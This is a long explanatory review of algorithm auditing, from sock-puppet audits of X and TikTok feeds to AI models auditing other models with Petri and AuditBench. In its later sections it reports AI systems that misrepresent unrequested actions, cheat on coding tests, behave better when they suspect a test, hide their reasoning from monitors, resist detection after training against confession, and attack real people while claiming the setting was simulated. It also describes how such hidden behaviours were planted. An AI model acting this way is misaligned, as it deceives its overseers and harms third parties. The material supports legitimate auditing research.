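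In symbols, let π be the fixed behaviour, S the detail visible to the platform and Y the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts. The quantity that the audit tries to estimate is:

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

E stands for the average over many accounts, s₀ for the original detail and s₁ for the altered one. If 6% of the posts shown to accounts with the older birth date were toxic, compared with 5% for the baseline group, Δ would be one percentage point. Δ includes knock-on effects, because if X initially shows the "older" accounts different posts, they will react to different material and their histories will move further from those of the baseline group.

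Changes to age, gender and location had little clear effect when averaged across all 14 personas. The effects on individual personas went in both directions and partly cancelled out, although the researchers treat that analysis as exploratory because it involved so many comparisons. An audit that reports only the average could miss unequal treatment of a particular group.

#### What the algorithm amplified

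The study's other measure compares the two feeds. For each account, the researchers calculated the daily share of posts of a given type, averaged it over days and then averaged the results over accounts. The amplification ratio is:

A = (average share in For You ÷ average share in Following − 1) × 100%

Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and, with amplification of 39.2%, about 5.4% of the For You feed. In the table, an asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero, meaning those results are compatible with no effect.

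| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

X's algorithm amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for both political groups, so it wasn't just showing people more of what they agreed with. However, the largest relative increase was not the largest change in what users saw. Political posts rose by more than five percentage points, from 38% to about 43%, while toxic posts rose by about one and a half points.

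The ratio describes the whole effect of switching feeds. Ranking is only part of the difference, because the For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X had some influence on the Following feed too, because each agent had chosen whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 sock puppets on X during the same election. They found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed users posts from outside their networks. That fits the newer finding, though both come from the same platform and period.

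#### Does it matter that the users were not people?

The agents behaved oddly in some ways. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked about 6% and followed a new author only 13 times in more than 240,000 actions. GPT-4o judged each post without any record of what the account had done before, so seeing the same subject or argument repeatedly could not change how an agent responded to it.

Morosini and colleagues reply that the audit needs behaviour that is the same across copies and realistic enough to trigger personalisation, not perfect imitation. This is a good defence of the experiment with altered profiles. If GPT-4o opens too many replies, and this adds the same amount to each group's result, subtracting one result from another removes the excess.

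The defence is weaker for the amplification results, especially the 80.3% increase in toxic posts for left-leaning personas. If those agents often opened the replies to hostile posts, and X's software treated this as interest, the For You feed would fill with similar posts. People who scrolled past the hostile posts might have seen a much smaller increase. The researchers acknowledge that the model's behaviour may have affected the size of the amplification.

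All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on a birth date or location when an account has little history. The results cover one platform in the weeks after an election, when politics was unusually prominent.

An AI-driven account can also search for the worst that a feed will deliver. In Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, the software learns by trial and error which actions push TikTok towards a chosen topic and mood. It scores each video from 0 to 1 for closeness to the topic and from 0 to 1 for negativity, and then calculates a reward:

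reward = 1 − (distance from the target ÷ √2)

If the target is (1, 1) and a video scores 0.9 and 0.8, the distance is about 0.22 and the reward about 0.84. The software increasingly repeats actions that tend to bring higher rewards. In one experiment, it drew twice as much negative mental-health content from TikTok as a comparison account did. Such a result would help a regulator test protections for children because it shows how extreme a feed can become, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users get such a feed.

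### Auditing with real users

Real users have years of history that no new account can match. Zannettou and colleagues collected data donations from 347 TikTok users for a study published in 2024. According to Yan and Wu, the study showed that engaging with videos quickly narrowed what people saw, and that follows and likes made their feeds more uniform.

However, someone who follows ten cookery channels probably liked cooking already, so a feed full of recipes may reflect that taste as much as the effect of following them. The researchers also can't repeat the test with the same person at a different age. Volunteers may differ from people who refuse, for instance by worrying less about privacy, and 347 people can't represent every kind of user on a platform with more than a billion.

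Privacy is a serious concern because a viewing history can reveal someone's health, politics or sexuality. Donated records may also be incomplete, as Mosnar and colleagues found when they requested the data from their own accounts.

Browser extensions give researchers more control because they can record a feed as the participant browses, or change it. Morosini and colleagues describe experiments that altered people's feeds in the browser, and others in which participants switched between an algorithmic and a chronological timeline, so that each person served as their own comparison. But an extension in a desktop browser can't record what happens in a phone app, and Kaplan and colleagues report that about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices.

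An end-user audit lets users decide what to investigate, whereas in most of these studies researchers choose the question and users supply the data. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes IndieLabel, a tool that Michelle Lam and colleagues built to audit Perspective API. Publishers use Perspective to score how toxic comments are. An IndieLabel user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. In about 30 seconds, the tool uses these ratings to train a model that predicts how that person would rate a much larger set. The user then picks a topic, sees where Perspective disagrees with the predictions, and can send examples and notes to the developer.

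Seventeen people without technical training tried it and found the kinds of problem that expert audits had already identified, along with some that experts had missed. For example, Perspective wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and comments about race or sexual assault. The user rates only a few comments, and a personal model uses those ratings to predict how the user would rate thousands more, so a single audit of several topics takes about half an hour. The main weakness is that the model's predictions may be wrong for unusual comments.

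Perspective isn't personalised, so IndieLabel addresses a different question from the X study, namely whose judgment should count when deciding that a system has failed. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the end-user approach to personalised advertising. With its tool, a user who suspects that ads depend on income, for example, can generate several fictional people who differ mainly in income, browse as each of them and compare the ads. The 15 study participants found the tool usable and noticed links between traits and ads. However, the fictional people's schedules and browsing histories may also differ, so differences in the ads are weaker evidence of cause than the results of the X experiment.

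Real users and test accounts suit different questions. An auditor who wants to know what teenagers in Germany saw last month needs data from teenagers there. Test accounts are better for finding out whether a declared age changed the feed. Histories donated by real users could also make test accounts more realistic, for example by showing how long people browse and how many accounts they follow.

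### When software labels the content

The drift audit covered 80,000 videos, too many for people to watch, so Pecher and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label them. They first tested it on 350 videos that people had labelled. It correctly identified the topic in 95–98% of them and the side taken in 90–100%, depending on the subject. The researchers note that they had found those videos by searching for each topic, which may have favoured clear-cut cases.

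Accuracy was lower in other studies. Two people checked 113 videos from the audit of ads to minors. One agreed with the model's choice of ad type for 90.3% of them, and the other for 88.5%. Yan and Wu used GPT-4o to classify the politics of TikTok comments, and it was right on 84 of a sample of 100. People also find that task difficult, because a short comment such as "he's finished" makes sense only with the video.

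A highly accurate classifier can still give misleading results when the content it looks for is rare. Suppose 4% of posts in one feed are toxic and 6% in another, so the true increase is 50%. A classifier finds 90% of toxic posts but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag 5.5% of posts in the first feed and 7.3% in the second, an increase of only 32%. About a third of the posts it flags in the first feed will be harmless.

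In that example, the errors are the same in both feeds and make the difference look smaller. If the classifier mislabels one group's slang as abuse more often than another's, it could create a difference where none exists. Auditors should therefore check samples from each feed and group they compare, because one overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this bias. For their labels of political and polarising posts on X, Morosini and colleagues used a hand-labelled set of 200 posts.

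Labelling errors can also change the feed itself. In the TikTok audits, a model decides during the session which videos the account should watch. Kaplan and colleagues found that their model recognised only 79% of cooking videos. An account set up to favour cooking would have skipped the rest, which may have given TikTok's recommender a weaker signal of interest. The error then affects both the account's history and the researchers' count.

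More accurate models won't settle every case, because people disagree about what counts as "toxic". In the IndieLabel study, some participants objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others objected to any use. An audit that counts toxic posts has to choose a definition, and a different choice could change the result.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

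Running automated accounts can breach a platform's terms of service. The papers on the advertising and drift audits both interpret Article 40(12) of the DSA as permitting such accounts for research on systemic risks in the EU. The article requires platforms to give researchers access to publicly accessible data, but it is less clear that this covers invented users.

In the United States, Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic and relied on a 2018 decision in Sandvig v. Barr, which they read as allowing researchers to break terms of service for their studies. The case concerned criminal liability under the anti-hacking law that had worried Sandvig and colleagues in 2014, so it doesn't stop a company from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract.

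Suspensions can bias an audit as well as interrupt it. If a platform removed accounts that gave an older age sooner than it removed the rest, the auditor would be comparing groups with different lengths of history. In Morosini and colleagues' audit of X, accounts were active for a median of 12 days out of a possible 24, with no significant difference between the four groups in how long accounts lasted. On TikTok, Pecher and colleagues lost no accounts, but bans cut short part of Mosnar and colleagues' audit, so an auditor can't count on finishing a planned series of tests.

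Test accounts also affect real users. Their likes and views raise the counts that those users see, and may influence what the platform recommends to them. Yan and Wu avoided likes and follows partly for this reason. The X agents never posted, but they liked about 14,000 posts.

### Building a model of the platform

Audits with test accounts are costly and hard to reproduce or transfer between platforms. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that researchers build a model of social media and use it in their audits. An auditor studying age groups, for instance, would query the model for user profiles that match the ages, genders and locations of a platform's real users. KInIT's *AI Auditology D.1.2 Final report* (2026) says the institute has developed ways to build and query such a model, which includes a representation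 of the user population.

With a model that also predicted a platform's recommendations, auditors could try thousands of scenarios without creating accounts or affecting anyone's feed, and then run only the most revealing ones on the real platform. Simulation can also expose weaknesses in the audits themselves. *Auditing the audits* tested sock-puppet methods on a simulated platform resembling Twitter and based on real behavioural data. The number of friends each account had and the length of its sessions affected the results, so an unrealistic choice of either could mislead an auditor.

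However, a model can reproduce only the patterns in its data. If TikTok changed how it treats users under 18, a model built from last year's recordings would go on predicting last year's feed. Auditors would still need live accounts or real users to check its predictions.

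## Can AI models audit other AI models?

In the audit of X, GPT-4o decided how each test account reacted to a post, but people wrote the personas and planned the comparison. Software can do more of the work when the system under test is a chatbot or an AI agent, because one model, the auditor, can invent a situation and play everyone else in it while the target model responds. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript.

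Petri is a widely used tool of this kind. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025, having already used similar auditing agents on its own models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built tests with a pre-release version of Petri and ran them on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How Petri runs an audit

A person first writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to create and the behaviour to look for in ordinary language. The auditor model plans the test and fills in whatever the seed leaves out. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), plays the user, and invents tools for the target. If the target asks to open a file, the auditor returns made-up contents, because the file doesn't exist.

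When the target refuses or the conversation drifts, the auditor can go back to an earlier message and try something else. A chatbot reached through a developer interface normally keeps no memory of the abandoned attempt, so the auditor can restart from exactly the same point. Researchers auditing TikTok could only approximate this by copying one account's viewing history to several new accounts.

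The judge then reads the transcript. According to the documentation for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default, and the judge can score it on 38 built-in dimensions, including sycophancy, concerning behaviour and admirable behaviour. Each score is from 1 to 10 and has a written justification that cites particular messages, so a person can check the score.

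Anthropic used Petri to study when models report wrongdoing by the organisation they work for. In some scenarios the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as a company putting sugar in candy. In one of these, the auditor might tell the target that it is an assistant at a confectionery firm, with access to files and email and broad freedom to act. Posing as a manager, the auditor then asks for a summary of some documents for tomorrow's meeting. As the target opens each document, the auditor writes its contents. They are all dull memos, and one mentions the sugar. The target might write the summary, or it might email a regulator. If it emails a regulator, the auditor invents a reply, and the judge later gives the transcript a high score for whistleblowing.

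Models sometimes tried to report the company in harmless cases like this one, and in another where a firm dumped clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that they may be following a familiar story pattern more than weighing harm. Removing one element of the scenario at a time supports part of that explanation. Models reported less when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, when the leadership was not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Removing the freedom to act cut GPT-5's average score from about 0.25 to below 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1.

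A researcher building that test by hand would have had to write the memos, program the email system and read every transcript. With Petri, trying a new idea takes minutes of a person's time.

### What the scores show

In its pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Average scores for "misaligned behaviour", a broad measure on which lower is better, ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o had the highest. Scores for deceiving the user were all below about 0.08.

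Anthropic designed the test and its own model ranked first, which is a reason for caution, but anyone can download the tool and repeat the comparison. The company also acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5 tended to generate speculation about whether it was being tested, which complicated the result.

The scores are useful for comparing models that have faced the same seeds, but a score of 0.15 does not mean that a model misbehaves 15% of the time. As Anthropic explains in *Petri 2.0* (2026), the absolute figures depend on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. If half the seeds offered a chance to deceive the user instead of a tenth, every model's deception score would probably rise.

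Version 2.0 of Petri, which Anthropic released in January 2026, added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. The new seeds cover situations such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Two auditor models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores. At 20 minutes per transcript, a person would need about 120 hours to read the transcripts for one target.

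Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, and newer models generally did better than their predecessors. The transcripts also showed that Grok 4 would take an action nobody had requested and then misrepresent what it had done when the user asked. An average score would hide this pattern, and separate counts of unrequested actions and lies wouldn't show that the two went together, so somebody had to read the conversations to see it.

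Petri is now a joint project of Meridian Labs and AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. This makes it somewhat more independent of a company whose models it tests. Its full set of tests typically takes a few hours, so an auditor can repeat it whenever a developer releases a new model. Meridian Labs warns that model providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, so chatbot auditors can lose access much as TikTok auditors can.

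### Testing the auditor with planted faults

A good Petri score could mean that a model behaves well or that the auditor missed something. To tell which, researchers need to test auditors on models whose faults are already known. In an earlier experiment, three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. But people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test, so it is hard to compare tools this way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent, which starts each investigation with no memory of earlier ones, to investigate 56 models built for the purpose.

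Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

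The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, in which evaluators had observed the behaviour, and then told these models that they were PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore used automated attacks to extract confessions and had another model rewrite the answers without the admission. They trained half the models only to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with a method called KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. There were 56 models in total because each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways and hidden in two ways.

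The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and change its system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model checked whether any of the guesses was right. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. This made 11,648 investigations across all targets, far more than any human team could carry out.

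| Tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | The target continues raw text outside the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The target writes what a user would say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The target has to continue a reply that begins with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Chat only | The agent asks questions and sets system prompts | 35.5% |
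| The same three tools without a helper | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent can read the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the target's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model made most of the difference. It wrote a varied batch of prompts, the tool ran them all on the target, and the agent received all the answers. User sampling, in which the target writes the user's side of a conversation, shows why this can work. The model that favoured Anthropic researchers kept producing users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to ask how it treated staff from different companies. On the targets with the milder training against confession, the agent found the favouritism in 15 or 14 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it. The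 agent rarely found it with chat alone.

Tools that read or changed the target's internals, known as white-box tools, helped less, although such access can in principle reveal much more. Their raw output was long and noisy, and the researchers had to filter it in several stages before the agent could use it. On the easiest group of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They sometimes helped the agent find what it missed by chatting. The agent detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts by chat. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into recognisable topics, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. But it also found the bias in 15 attempts with prefilling and in 15 with text completion using a helper.

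Black-box tools may help outside auditors less than their success suggests. Text completion requires control over the raw text that enters the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. Many leading models no longer allow prefilling either, according to Meridian Labs, and Petri now leaves it off by default. An outside auditor may therefore be limited to something close to the chat-only condition (35.5%).

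### Why useful tools did not help the agent more

The researchers had tested each tool separately by checking whether its output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check added little when an agent used them.

The agent often barely used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent had prefilling, it tended to start the target's reply with words the target would probably have written anyway. With a helper model, the agent doesn't need to think of good inputs or keep trying.

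Tools could also displace better work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model would resist being shut down, which were unrelated to the planted faults. Petri did help with excessive agreement with users, a behaviour that emerges over a long conversation. The agent identified it in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. On a model that withheld information to protect animals, however, its successes fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues had used Petri's default seeds, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage, so these results reflect the choice of seeds more than the method.

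The agent did not always understand the good clues it was given. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the answer, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a target that became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The agent read this as sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

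Some of these failures should shrink with a better agent, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it. The target's training may be harder to overcome. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the KTO training. In the latter group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

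The difference makes sense because a model that has read thousands of documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when given raw text to complete, while a model that has only seen examples has no such description to repeat. The raw-text tool, used with a helper, found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group. Models with real faults have rarely been trained on 40,000 documents describing them, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to an audit in practice. Even that figure may be too high because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, training that targets one narrow behaviour can leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually during ordinary training.

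Less subtle faults are easier to find. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company's pre-release audits could catch a model trained to overtly sabotage Anthropic.

### Judges and false alarms

People can read only a small share of the transcripts, so the results depend mostly on the judge model. In Petri 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both judges and targets. Each therefore scored its own conversations, and might have been lenient towards answers similar to those it would write. Averaging over judges from three companies reduces the effect of one judge's bias, but doesn't remove a bias that all three share. It would be useful to check whether each judge ranks its own company's models higher than the other two judges do.

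Human readers also make mistakes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a quick test of whether Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat on programming tasks. Peralice skimmed the runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was faulty, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. A judge that checks code or tool records has an advantage over any reader, human or AI, who relies on the target model's own account.

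AuditBench's scoring method also hides wrong guesses. An investigation counted as a success if one of its ten guesses was correct, even if the other nine were wrong. In a real audit, nobody knows which guess is right, so someone has to investigate all ten. Honesty steering made this problem worse because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

False alarms matter most when the problem is rare, as with toxic posts in a feed. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an expert carry out research projects, some honestly and some with deliberate sabotage, and asked people with AI assistance to tell them apart. At one threshold, these auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. If only 10 of 1,000 projects involved sabotage, auditors flagging at the same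 rates would catch about five of those and wrongly flag 307 of the 990 honest ones, so fewer than two alarms in a hundred would be real. The best AI models working alone probably did somewhat better than the people on the same material, but not by enough to solve this problem.

Petri uses its judge as a filter, ranking the transcripts so that people can read the worst ones first. This works well for finding examples of bad behaviour. It is much weaker for estimating how common the behaviour is, unless someone also reads a random sample of the transcripts that the judge passed.

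### Shared blind spots

An auditor model and its target may have the same gaps if they were trained on similar text or built by the same company. If both treat a misleading answer as normal, the auditor won't probe it and a similar model acting as judge won't mark it down. Anthropic acknowledged in its first release that using current AI systems as auditors fundamentally limits the tests.

A second auditor helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. If two auditors each miss 30% of faults, both will miss 9% if their misses are unrelated and 30% if they miss the same faults. The evidence so far suggests that AI auditors fall somewhere in between. Shenoy and colleagues had three leading models each audit the sabotaged research under two procedures. Taking the better of the two diagnoses of each flaw raised the models' scores by eight to ten percentage points, although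 this assumes that someone can tell which diagnosis is better.

Some blind spots come from the people who write the tests. Petri tests for what its seeds describe, and its developers wrote many of the early seeds with sabotage and self-preservation in mind. Anthropic advises seed writers to draw on real incidents and to include situations that seem implausible today, and it invites outsiders to contribute.

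### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is possibly being tested, which can change how it behaves. Unlike special answers that a company deliberately gives auditors, this change comes from the model, and the company may not want it.

Models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. AISI tested recent models before their release and published the results in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

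A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic tried to measure the effect of this suspicion by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model connected signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure doesn't show how much the model's behavior changed or in what direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better or worse than usual, or choose a different but equally acceptable answer.

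One worry is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Peralice found an example of this in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

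In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. In an experiment, telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective and telling it a wrong one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

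These findings conflict less than they seem to. The line that peralice added told the model not only that it was being tested but also that its behaviour was being measured. A model that correctly guesses that an auditor is looking for cheating may stop cheating, while one that thinks a safety warning is part of a puzzle may try to get around it. If so, auditors should find out both whether a model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is about.

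Asking may not be enough, because many measures of evaluation awareness count how often a model says it suspects a test, and a model can act on a suspicion it never writes down. AISI found that, without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be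 more widespread than the company believes.

### Making tests harder to recognise

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to remove clues that a scenario is a test. It distinguishes clues inherent in the task from those caused by poor scenario design. A test of whether a model will abuse its authority has to give it unusual authority, and removing that would defeat the purpose. Implausible users, inconsistent file contents and obvious bait are design flaws that can be removed.

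Anthropic rewrote existing seeds to include specific names, places and background, and made opportunities to misbehave appear later and less conspicuously. It also added a realism classifier, a model that checks each message from the auditor and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced voiced awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so a model that had voiced awareness in 40 of 100 conversations would still do so in about 21 after a 47.3% drop.

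Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced unspoken awareness. It tested them on models available in January 2026, and they may not work as well on Mythos 5.2. In the current version of Petri, the realism filter is off by default.

The added realism also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had overlooked the bait among the mundane material. An auditor who makes a test more realistic therefore needs to check that the target noticed the opportunity before crediting it with restraint.

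Another approach is to leave the clues in place and measure their effect by running the same scenario with and without a line about testing, or with different stated objectives. This takes more runs, but it shows how much a result depends on what the model is told. Peralice's and OpenAI's experiments both worked this way.

Auditors also have to decide how to interpret bad behaviour by a model that thought the situation was fake. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its victims were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*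 recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

That advice is sound for establishing that a model is capable of the behaviour, but not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that tests can overstate that frequency as well as understate it. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), it places adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and the monitoring of models during training and deployment. An outside auditor can copy the fixed tests and the adversarial audits, but comparing them with real use requires records that only the company holds.

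## How many tests does an audit need, and when can it stop?

An audit usually covers only a sample of a system's decisions, so any gap it measures is an estimate. In the earlier lending example, the software approved 120 of 200 applicants in one group and 100 of 200 in the other, a gap of ten percentage points. A different 400 applicants would probably have produced a different gap. Before telling a regulator that the lender broke a rule, the auditor needs to know how much the gap could vary from sample to sample.

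### The margin of error of a gap

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, estimate the demographic parity gap from the approval rates among the audited members of each group. Each rate varies by chance. If a group's true rate is p and the auditor tests n of its members, the variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two groups' variances, and its square root is the standard error. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap:

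margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For the lender, this comes to 9.7 percentage points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 20 points, so the auditor learns very little from 400 applicants.

The same formula gives n, the number of queries to plan for in each group. When both approval rates are near 50%, it simplifies to n = 0.5 × (1.96 ÷ margin)². A margin of ±0.05, or five percentage points, requires about 770 queries per group. A margin of ±0.01 requires about 19,200, because five times the precision takes 25 times as many queries.

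The precision an auditor needs depends on how close the system is to the limit. Suppose a rule caps the gap at five points. If the true gap is 12 points, a margin of error of seven points is just enough to show a breach, and that takes about 400 queries per group. If the true gap is four points, the auditor needs a margin of one point to show compliance. Even then, about half of such audits would be inconclusive, because the estimate is as likely to land above four points as below it. For an 80% chance of a clear answer, the auditor would need about 39,000 queries per group, roughly twice as many as the one-point margin requires.

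Subgroups and new versions multiply these figures. With 20 kinds of user and a new version every month for a year, an audit needs about 185,000 queries per platform for a margin of five points, and 4.6 million for a margin of one point. The plan in the first section, with 30 sessions for each kind of user, would measure the gap in a yes-or-no outcome only to within about 25 points. Software can send millions of queries to an open interface, but not if a company limits requests or a platform bans test accounts.

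The formula also assumes independent observations, but posts shown to the same account are not independent. If posts within one feed have a correlation of 0.05, then 240 posts from one account carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. Morosini and colleagues therefore used the account rather than the post as the unit when estimating uncertainty in the effects of changing a profile on X. For the amplification results, they took the stricter approach of resampling whole personas, of which they had only 14.

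### Choosing each query

An auditor can sometimes use far fewer queries by choosing each one based on the previous answers. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income exceeds a secret cutoff somewhere between £0 and £100,000. The auditor asks about an applicant on £50,000, then about one on £25,000 or £75,000 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the remaining range. Fourteen queries locate the cutoff to within about £6. If the auditor knows how incomes are distributed in each group, they can then calculate each group's approval rate without testing anyone else.

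Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, extend this idea to more complicated models. Their auditor knows the make-up of the population and the family of models the company uses, such as all linear scoring rules. The auditor tracks every model in the family that matches the answers so far, and works out the largest and smallest gaps these models would produce. The auditor then chooses the query that minimises the number of further queries needed in the worst case. When the largest and smallest gaps are close enough, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. Finding the best query is computationally infeasible in general, so Yan and Zhang designed a practical approximation.

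For linear rules and normally distributed features, the number of queries depends mainly on the number of features. With ten features and a maximum error of one percentage point, the algorithm needs about 560 queries, based on a count of its steps, compared with 38,400 for random sampling across both groups. However, some of the algorithm's queries describe applicants more than 30,000 standard deviations from the average, and a real lender's software would probably reject them as invalid.

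Yan and Zhang also ran small experiments with real data on criminal defendants and students, using simple models and 20 to 120 queries. One or the other of their two active methods generally had a lower average error than random sampling, but neither was better at every budget.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that can handle more than two groups. Each query submits one person from every group, and the company reveals only which of them the model favours. On the defendant data, with a linear model and two groups, the method's error was about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for Yan and Zhang's method, though both are far more precise than an audit needs.

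Their more useful result explains when active choice works, a question Yan and Zhang had left open. The difficulty depends on how many comparisons could each be the only one on which a model differs from a fair one. Suppose that for each of 1,000 comparisons, the family includes a model that differs from a fair one on that comparison alone. The auditor may then have to check all 1,000. If there is no limit to the number of such comparisons, the method falls back on learning from random examples.

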